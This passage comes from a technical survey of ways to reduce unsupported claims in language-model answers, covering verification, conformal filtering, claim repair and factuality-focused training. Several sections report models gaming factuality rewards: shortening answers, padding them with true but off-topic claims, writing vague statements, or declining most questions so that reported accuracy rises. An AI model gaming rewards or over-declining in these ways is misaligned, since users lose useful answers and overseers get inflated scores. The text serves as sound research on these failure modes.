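| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with comparison step | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The full method cut unsupported claims by about half and lost few supported ones. Hiding the draft raised precision by about three points over the joint version, and the explicit comparison added nearly eight more. Hiding the draft made a bigger difference when the model listed people of a given profession born in a given city. The share of correct names was 17% in the drafts, 29% with the joint version, and 36% when the model answered all the questions together in a prompt without the draft. However, the lists lost more correct content. In that last version, the average number of correct names fell from 0.59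 to 0.38, while wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68.

The same experiment supports the idea that a model can often answer questions correctly about facts it gets wrong in a draft. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. The form of the question also mattered. The researchers found that models tended to agree with questions that repeated the claim, such as "Was she born at Windsor Castle?", whether or not the claim was right.

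Hiding the draft cannot help if the model has learned something false. It would give the same wrong birthplace twice, and the error would pass the check. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for specialised fields such as engineering, where a model's knowledge is often incomplete or out of date. In the 2023 tests, the search-based chatbot Perplexity still did better on very rare facts. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested answering the questions with a search engine, which would make the method similar to RARR. Other systems use a probe of the model's internal activations to flag passages for editing. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), the model either retracts or corrects the flagged passages.

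### Deleting claims with a statistical guarantee

RARR and Chain-of-Verification reduce errors, but nobody can say in advance by how much. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, wanted users to be able to request answers that are entirely supported at least 90% of the time. Their method is based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases with known outcomes to set a safe margin for new ones.

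The method needs a calibration set of questions and model answers whose claims people have already checked. It also needs a score for each claim, with higher scores for claims that are more likely to be right. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best results by having GPT-4 answer each question five more times and counting how many of those answers contained the claim.

For each calibration answer *i*, the method finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every unsupported claim:

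$$r_i = \min\{t : \text{every claim in answer } i \text{ that scores above } t \text{ is supported}\}$$

An answer's threshold is the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim. Suppose the biography of Mary I is one of the calibration answers. Its claims are scored with the confidence values from the earlier example and checked against the web. The false Windsor claim scores 0.40 and the claim about the gardener's ring scores 0.05. Every claim scoring above 0.40 is supported, so the threshold for this answer is 0.40. An answer with no unsupported claims gets the lowest possible threshold.

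The method then sorts the thresholds of all *n* calibration answers. If the user accepts an error in a share α of answers, it takes the threshold in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration answers and an error allowance of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9, or 90. Suppose the 90th smallest threshold is 0.85. The system deletes every claim in a new answer that scores 0.85 or less and has a language model join the remaining claims into a text. If the biography of Mary were a new answer, it would lose the ring, Windsor and the true claim about Winchester (0.70), and keep the other nine claims.

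The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. A new answer also has a threshold that would remove all its unsupported claims, although nobody knows what it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all 100 are sorted together. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, and in that case a cut-off at the 90th calibration threshold removes every unsupported claim. If no two thresholds are equal, the full result is

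$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{every surviving claim is supported}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

which is between 90% and 91% in this example.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the scores being accurate. It would hold even if they were random, but the method would then have to delete far more of the answer to meet it.

Conformal factuality also has a stricter guarantee than Selective Abstraction, which limits the share of unsupported claims. Conformal factuality aims for 90% of answers to contain no unsupported claims. If each claim in a twelve-claim answer had an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, only about 28% of answers would contain none.

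Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets, checking the claims by hand with Google. At first, fewer than a third of the biographies were entirely supported. Deleting around half of the claims raised this to about 80%. For ordinary questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of entirely supported answers by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, deleting a tenth of the claims raised it by about the same amount.

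The edited answers can be very plain. GPT-4's biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore described his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian. After deletion, it included only that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933.

The guarantee covers the surviving claims, but it covers the finished text only if the model that joins them in the last step adds nothing. He, Yen and colleagues found that even strong models often add something when writing from a given list of claims. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing readers the list of claims beside the text so that they can check the joining step themselves.

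### What the guarantee does not cover

The 90% is an average over questions like those in the calibration set. It doesn't apply to any single answer, and it can hide large differences between kinds of question. If nine in ten questions are about famous people and 95% of the answers to those are entirely supported, the average will be 90% even if only 45% of the answers about obscure people are entirely supported. The published figure would then badly mislead someone asking about an obscure person.

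Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that using a single threshold for keeping claims in biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo led to a higher error rate for people whose Wikipedia pages were rarely viewed. They replaced it with a threshold that depends on features of the question, such as its topic or the popularity of its subject. The guarantee then holds within each group the developer specifies in advance. To achieve this, the method keeps more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

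They also found a way to delete fewer claims. When GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the method had to delete almost all of the answer to guarantee, with 90% probability, that everything left was supported. The researchers instead let the probability vary from question to question, choosing it so that about 70% of the claims would usually survive. For the shingles question, the probability fell to 63%, and nearly the whole answer remained. The stated probabilities were well calibrated.

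A reader who sees "63%" learns that there may be a 37% chance of at least one unsupported claim, but not which claim it is. For medical advice, this may be little better than the original answer. With better scores, a filter can keep more text without weakening the guarantee. Cherian and colleagues combined four scores and raised the average share of claims kept at the 90% level from 24% to 39% on medical questions, though the filter still deleted most of what the model had written.

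Two papers continue this work. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also gives a separate guarantee for each group. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) predicts a threshold from the wording of the question, then corrects that prediction using a second calibration set. This gives a guarantee that holds on average.

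None of this protects against a new kind of question or a change of model. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a threshold using Mohri and Hashimoto's annotated GPT-4 output and applied it to answers by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of fully supported answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones.

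Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought the share of fully supported answers back up to the target, but it also left many more answers empty. An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims, so a system can meet a high target by returning empty answers. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and how many keep enough to answer the question.

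Deletion causes a different problem when claims depend on each other. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number *i* and got one of them wrong. The method removed the wrong step and the final sum, leaving two correct steps from which a reader could finish the calculation. In a longer proof, a true step may make no sense without the step before it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a stricter standard called coherent factuality, which also requires the remaining steps to follow from one another. Applying it requires information about which steps depend on which, and this may be unavailable.

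Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, avoid deletion by choosing between whole answers. The model writes several answers, and a second model gives each claim a score *s* between 0 and 1. Multiplying the scores of an answer's *K* claims gives a score for the whole answer, which must reach a calibrated threshold τ:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K} s_i \ge \tau$$

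The system picks from the answers that pass, and "I don't know" is always an option. With the confidence values used earlier, the full biography of Mary scores about 0.01, while a draft containing only the nine claims with the highest confidence scores 0.77. A threshold of 0.75 would accept only the shorter draft, but the method can return that draft only if the model happens to write it.

In tests with 20 answers per question from Llama-3.3-70B, both this method and deletion met their targets. On mathematics problems, deletion left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%, while more solutions stayed complete under the new method. On biographies, the new method's answers contained more claims, but it declined to answer more often. When Emmenegger and colleagues counted the refusals, their language-model judge rated deletion higher. Deletion removes something from nearly every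 answer, whereas choosing between whole answers leaves answers to easy questions intact and declines to answer hard ones.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared deleting unsupported claims with two alternatives. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on given documents. Human annotators had marked the unsupported passages in these answers. A trained detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers as containing unsupported content. The annotators had marked errors in 740 of these and none in the other 176.

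The system split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model, compared each claim with the source document and estimated the probability that the document supported it. Every claim below 50% went on to repair, which made 3,014 in total. The three methods treated these claims as follows:

- Deletion removed all of them.
- Replacement swapped a claim for the part of the source that shared the most words with it. If the substitute failed a second check, the system deleted the claim.
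- Rewriting had a smaller model reword the claim to fit the source. If the new version failed, the system tried replacement, and then deletion.

The second check tested whether the new text was supported and whether it contained numbers, dates or names that were not in the source. It rejected many repairs. Replacement still deleted about 75% of the 3,014 claims and rewriting deleted about 54%, so the comparison is between deleting all of the claims and deleting somewhat fewer.

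Three language models then checked each complete answer against its source. The table shows the share of answers in which they found unsupported content and the share of the text that remained.

| Measure | Original | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content, according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Unsupported content, according to Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
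| Unsupported content, according to Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

The rates differ widely between judges, but the methods rank in the same order. Deletion leaves the least unsupported content and the least text, and rewriting leaves the most of both. For Llama, the difference between replacement and rewriting is small enough to be due to chance.

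None of the methods came close to removing all unsupported content from the answers. Qwen-2.5-32B both selected the claims to repair and evaluated the finished answers. Even after the system deleted every claim the model had flagged, the model found unsupported content in over half of the answers when it evaluated each one as a whole.

One answer said that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source mentioned the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed the whole claim, including the part the source supported. Replacement inserted the source's sentence about the 15 years, and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Splitting the claim in two before checking it would have let deletion keep the prison term too.

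In another case, an answer described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements. Rewriting cut this to "The ambiance is classy and casual." Replacement swapped it for a sentence from the source that called the menu scattered and overwhelming. The new sentence was fully supported, but it changed the subject and turned praise into criticism. The figures for how much text was kept count this replacement as preserved content, so they don't measure whether the answer still contains what it should.

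Repair also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that the annotators had judged clean, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each one it edited. Mulakkayala and colleagues traced this to the checker. Among the claims they could match to the human annotations, it caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but the annotators had marked only 40% of the claims it flagged. Some of the other 60% may be errors that the annotators missed.

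False alarms would matter more in better drafts. About 17% of the matched claims were unsupported, and the checker also flagged about 27% of the rest. If only 2 claims in 100 were unsupported, a checker with the same error rates would delete about 2 bad claims and 27 good ones.

Current models also remove sound claims when they revise. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), a judge labelled 52% of the 482 claims in a set of paragraphs as supported and 5% as overstated or contradicted. The GPT models were at least twice as likely to retract an overstated claim as a supported one. But supported claims were about ten times as common, so they still made up about a third of the claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra retracted.

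## The view that the model should be trained against a claim checker

Some researchers would rather use a claim checker during training than edit each draft claim by claim, which takes time on every answer and removes sound claims along with bad ones. If a checker can score the claims in an answer, developers can train the model to write answers that score well. The trained model then needs no search engine or editor when it answers.

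Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* that pretraining alone does not reward accuracy. Their example is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that always answered "idk, probably Paris?" would be right, but it would do badly in pretraining because most real texts word the answer differently. Pretraining would favour a model that spread its probability over many wordings and many places, including wrong ones, because it would predict those texts better. An accuracy score can penalise the wrong places directly.

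### Preferring the more accurate of two answers

Tian and colleagues started with small Llama models from Meta. For each of 296 well-known people, a model wrote ten biographies, and the FActScore checker measured the factual precision of each one against Wikipedia. The researchers used these scores instead of human labels to pick the better biography in each of the 45 possible pairs per person, and they dropped ties.

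They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here *y<sub>w</sub>* is the better answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the worse one. π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability the starting model assigned to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At first the two models are identical and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, making the better answer twice as likely and the worse one half as likely lowers the loss to 0.63.

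The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on 59 new people and on questions about 50 new medical conditions.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Precision, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Meta's own chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| DPO with FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |
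| DPO with the model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |

Training on the FActScore pairs cut the share of unsupported claims by 58% in biographies and 40% in medical answers, compared with Meta's chat version. Since the same checker had chosen the training pairs, the model might have learned to score well on the checker without becoming more accurate. However, human raters also found a large gain. They judged biographies from the older Llama 1 to be 58% accurate without DPO and 85% accurate with it.

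For the last row of the table, Tian and colleagues used no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, had a Llama model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by how often the most common answer came up. This avoids the need for good documents, but it would reward a misconception that the model repeats every time.

Ranking whole answers has a drawback when each answer mixes true and false claims. If one biography of Mary I has 83% precision and another has 70%, DPO makes everything in the first more likely, including its invented ring for the gardener, and also makes the true claims in the second less likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence and trains only on the correct sentences in the better answer and the incorrect sentences in the worse one.

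### Why more accurate training text can backfire

Training the model on answers more accurate than its own might seem simpler. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B in *FLAME*. They gave the model retrieved documents, which made its biographies much more accurate, and then trained it to write such biographies without the documents.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
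|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, with documents supplied | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating the biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the more accurate examples made the model less accurate, and severely so with DPO. The documents contained details that the model had never learned, so the training probably taught it to guess, as fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can do. Ranking the model's own answers avoids this, because the model could have written every answer in the training set from memory.

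Ordinary chat training can also make a model's claims less accurate. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Llama 2 70B had a precision of 53.1% on biographies when shown five examples, 44.7% after fine-tuning on answers written by people, and 42.3% after DPO for helpfulness. The helpfulness score favoured long, detailed answers. People who compare answers can also prefer a fluent false one, so *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) swaps the labels in such pairs before training.

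FLAME changes both stages of training. The model first sorts requests into those that need facts and those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual requests, it learns from its own answers instead of human ones. In the DPO stage, it learns from two sets of answer pairs, one ranked by helpfulness and the other by factual precision.

FLAME raised precision on biographies to 47.9%. Compared with ordinary training, unsupported claims per biography fell from 35.0 to 28.5, and supported claims rose from 24.6 to 25.9. A language-model judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of the ordinarily trained model 51.2% of the time, so they seemed no less helpful. When Lin and colleagues ran DPO on the ordinary fine-tuned model with only the pairs ranked by precision, precision was similar (47.1%), but the judge preferred its answers only 40.8% of the time.

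### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Researchers usually collect preference pairs once, before training, so the pairs don't reflect how the model changes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and each one is scored. Chen and colleagues applied this method to long answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (ICML 2026). They first had to speed up the claim checker, VeriScore, which took about two minutes per answer. Running its steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds.

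They were partly responding to a problem with the reasoning models of early 2025. On six sets of long-form questions, DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, ten points below DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, 13 points below Qwen-2.5-32B. QwQ-32B gave more supported claims per answer than its counterpart, but DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause was training aimed at mathematics and programming, where facts about the world matter little. Reasoning itself does not necessarily increase errors. In the later HalluHard tests, GPT-5.2 hallucinated less on legal cases when it reasoned, and DeepSeek hallucinated about as much with reasoning as without it.

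Their reward has to prevent two shortcuts. A model can raise its precision by saying very little, and it can raise both precision and detail by reciting true facts about something else, as in the answer about Leon Wildes that was mostly about immigration law. For an answer with *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{the answer beats a reference answer}]$$

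The first term is close to factual precision, the second rises with the number of supported claims, and the third is μ if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. The table gives rewards for four hypothetical answers, using natural logarithms and μ = 0.1.

| Answer | Beats the reference? | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
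|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, supported | No | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 50 claims, all supported | Yes | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.47 |
| 50 claims, all supported, off topic | No | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.37 |
| 50 claims, 40 supported | Yes | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.26 |

The one-claim answer scores poorly even when λ is 0, because the extra 1 in the denominator halves its precision term but hardly affects a long answer's. The relevance term is a weaker safeguard, because an entirely true but off-topic answer still gets a higher reward than a relevant answer in which a fifth of the claims are unsupported.

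The reward also affects which uncertain claims are worth including. With λ = 0, adding a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being supported exceeds the current value of *F*/(*T* + 1). That threshold is 78% for the last answer in the table. At λ = 0.1 it drops to about 70%, because each additional supported claim also increases the reward for detail.

During training, the model writes four answers to each question. Answers that score above the average of the four are made more likely, and the others less likely. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most precise answers, then trained it this way. Their main version used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. The last column of the table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

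| Question set | Precision before | Precision after | Supported claims before | Supported claims after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.4% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.3% | 30.7 | 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 30.7 | 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biographies | 25.9% | 47.1% | 10.3 | 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory (hard) | 22.2% | 54.8% | 7.8 | 20.2 | 47.1% |
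| FactBench (hard) | 53.3% | 77.1% | 28.3 | 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Average | 45.0% | 68.1% | 23.5 | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Average precision rose by 23 points, and the answers contained 23% more supported claims. Training with DPO instead gave almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. Even after reinforcement learning, more than half of the claims in biographies were unsupported, so anyone needing reliable biographies would still want retrieval or checking.

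Chen and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the reward removed.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
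| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second version has the highest precision, and only the last version makes more supported claims, but the judge liked the second version's answers least. Choosing by precision alone would therefore have meant choosing the wrong model. The second version had padded its answers with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

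### Losing the whole reward for one error

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler reward. An answer earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker reads the whole answer at once without splitting it into claims, which makes it two to four times as fast as VeriScore in the paper's set-up.

Under this rule, an extra claim can never raise the reward, and an answer that says nothing gets the full reward. If a claim has a 10% chance of contradicting a document, adding it to an answer cuts the expected reward by a tenth, even if the claim would be useful. The model still gives detailed answers only because the training also penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. When that penalty was too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

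With a suitable penalty, training reduced the average share of unsupported claims from Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, from 61.9% to 37.5% on two sets of long-form questions, a relative reduction of 39%. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims.

The checker looks for contradictions, so it should let through claims that no document mentions, such as Mary's gift to her gardener. The evaluation was stricter and counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it. The improvement on that measure suggests that training a model to avoid contradictions also reduces unsupported claims, possibly because both errors come from guessing and the model learns to guess less.

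Chen, Asai and colleagues compared their all-or-nothing reward with one based on VeriScore. The VeriScore reward reduced unsupported claims nearly as much, to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward. The VeriScore-trained model wrote vaguer statements that were easy to support. Each such statement raises a partial score but adds nothing under the all-or-nothing rule.

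The all-or-nothing reward also taught the model to decline short questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, the model declined 55% of the time when it had the option. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. When told to guess, it was right as often as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

### Rewarding the model for using what it knows

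A model that drops its doubtful claims may still leave out facts that it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, want training to bring out those facts as well. Their method, KLCF, prepares two resources before reinforcement learning starts:

- A checklist for each question. The pretrained model answers the question, a checker compares its claims with Wikipedia, and the important supported claims go on the list.
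- A small truthfulness model, trained on the supported and refuted claims to estimate the probability that a claim is true.

The checklist contains only claims that the pretrained model produced itself. If the model correctly wrote that Mary was born at Greenwich, that fact can go on the list, and a later answer loses reward if it leaves out Greenwich or says Windsor. Training therefore does not push the model to state facts it never produced, which avoids the problem that Lin and colleagues found with biographies written from documents.

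The factual part of the reward is

$$R = \kappa \cdot \frac{c}{c+d+m} + \lambda \cdot \frac{c}{c+d} + \mu \cdot \bar{p}$$

where *c*, *d* and *m* are the numbers of checklist items that the answer states correctly, contradicts and omits, and $\bar{p}$ is the average probability that the truthfulness model gives to the answer's claims. The weights κ, λ and μ add up to 1. The next table compares different weights for Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is the test of long answers from *HalluLens*, and its recall is the capped count of supported claims used in F<sub>1</sub>@*K*.

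| Reward | Precision, FActScore biographies | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% |
| Checklist and truthfulness, half each | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% |

The truthfulness score alone gave the most precise answers but cut recall almost in half. Combining the two parts raised precision without lowering recall. The gain in precision was smaller when training started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Its precision on biographies rose from 61.1% to 65.0%, while its LongWiki recall rose from 54.8% to 70.8%, so KLCF mainly led that version to include more of its existing knowledge.

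KLCF needs no searches during reinforcement learning, and its reward takes about two seconds to compute, compared with 11 for VeriScore. Other researchers read the reward from the model's internal activations instead. Training can be combined with retrieval to cover facts that a model never learned. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) rewards answers written from retrieved documents for how much verified information they contain, and reports higher factual recall and faithfulness on LongFact.

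### What suppressing unsupported claims costs

All of these rewards try to stop the model from becoming accurate by saying less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured how much content different rewards suppress. They trained Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they used the same 4,000 training questions and settings and changed only the reward.

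Half of the questions came with a document. For every question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a list of points that a good answer should contain, and a third model merged the two lists. Some points were required and others optional. An answer that includes *r* of the *R* required points gets a coverage score of 0.8 × *r*/*R*. It can earn the remaining 0.2, in proportion to the optional points it includes, only if it includes every required point. For example, if a checklist on Mary I had five required and four optional points, an answer with four required points and all the optional ones would score 0.64, while an answer with all five required points and one optional point would score 0.85.

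The researchers call an answer grounded if a checker finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in it. Let *G* be 1 for a grounded answer and 0 otherwise, *C* the coverage score, *F* the number of supported sentences, and *W* 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. They compared the five rewards below. The last two columns show each reward for two invented answers. The short answer has three supported sentences and covers one of five required points. The full answer covers all five, with 20 supported sentences and one unsupported sentence, and the judge prefers it.

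| Reward | Formula | Short answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding only | *G* | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Grounding, detail, relevance | *G* + 0.1 log(1 + *F*) + 0.1*W* | 1.14 | 0.40 |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.5*G* + 0.5*C* | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*W* | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Checklist only | *C* | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The second reward adapts the one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, replacing the precision term with the all-or-nothing *G*. The mixed reward still favours the short answer, but by much less, and it would give the full answer 0.92 if the model removed the one unsupported sentence. With the grounding-only reward, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that each contain an unsupported sentence, because they all score 0.

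Wang and colleagues then tested the trained models on FACTS Grounding (questions about supplied documents), on LongFact, and on biographies with and without the person's Wikipedia page. They also used CL-bench, which tests whether a model can apply new information from a supplied text, and a creative writing task, in which a judge compared each piece with one from a fixed opponent. Both of these tasks were unlike the training questions. The results for Qwen3-4B were as follows.

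| Reward | Share of answers grounded | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer | CL-bench | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Grounding, detail, relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
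| Mixed | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

Rewarding only grounding nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but lowered coverage by more than a quarter. Rewarding only the checklist raised coverage but lowered the share of fully supported answers to less than one in ten. The mixed reward improved both measures, but it improved grounding less than a third as much as the grounding-only reward did. The second reward shows the limits of counting claims, because its answers contained more factual sentences than the original model's but covered fewer of the points the questions called for.

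However, the average for coverage combines very different results from the four tests. Each test's score, averaged over the two judges, shows where the loss occurred.

| Coverage, Qwen3-4B | Original | Grounding only | Mixed | Checklist only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| LongFact | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Biographies with the Wikipedia page | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
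| Biographies from memory | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

About 70% of the drop in average coverage under the grounding-only reward comes from biographies written from memory. Coverage collapsed on that test under every reward, including the one based only on coverage, so suppression can't be the reason. Of the other three tests, the grounding-only reward reduced coverage only on FACTS Grounding, where the loss was large.

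The evidence of suppression is clearer in the Llama-based model. The two rewards without a checklist raised its share of grounded answers from 0.21 to about 0.5, but cut its coverage from 0.36 to between 0.16 and 0.22, and coverage fell on every test. In early runs with the grounding-only reward, its answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short answers. The mixed reward raised grounding to around 0.4 and coverage to about 0.45.

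The harm also spread to other tasks. With the grounding-only reward, Qwen's win rate in creative writing fell by half. A model that has learned to avoid unsupported sentences is likely to write poor fiction, since nothing in a story has a source. The Llama-based model's score on CL-bench fell from 0.064 to about 0.02 under both rewards that lacked a checklist. CL-bench also scores answers against checklists, which gave the checklist rewards some advantage, but that doesn't explain why the original model did better than the models trained only for grounding.

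### Attempts to reproduce the gains

The published results are hard to compare because they come from different models, questions and checkers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five methods, including FLAME and the reward for precision, detail and relevance, but could not fully reproduce any of them.

When Amatya and colleagues repeated the experiment, FLAME improved precision on biographies by 2.6 points over ordinary training, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. Their results did not support the claim that FLAME does this without reducing helpfulness, since a judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. They used the original 70-billion-parameter model, but they had to replace the reward models, which Lin and colleagues never released, and they used a newer judge. Either change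 may account for some of the difference.

The result for the precision, detail and relevance reward was even weaker. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21 in the original, and the number of supported claims fell. This was a limited test, because the run had about a tenth of the published training and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The run did support the worry about relevance, because the reward rose with the number of true claims that did not address the question. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies. The relevance term added only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

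Amatya and colleagues also applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the results in the same way. Only two methods showed statistically significant improvements over the untrained model. The precision, detail and relevance reward produced a small gain after they removed irrelevant claims. FAITH, a method whose training uses short factual questions, had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, but this gain was misleading because its fine-tuning stage had cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and its answers averaged 0.4 supported claims.

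Another of the five, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns 3*p* − 1 points on average, so declining is better whenever *p* is below two thirds. On 500 hard factual questions, the published KnowRL model declined 93% of the time, compared with 10% for the model it was trained from. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because it leaves out declined questions.

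## Does the model register which of its claims are false?

The KnowRL model could have kept its correct answers if it had been able to separate them from its wrong ones. Any method that withholds uncertain claims needs a measurable signal that differs between true and false claims, such as how much the model's answers vary or what its internal activations contain. Without one, a threshold removes true and false claims at the same rate. Retrieval and outside checking don't need such a signal, because a document can show that Mary I was born at Greenwich even if the model gives Windsor with full confidence.

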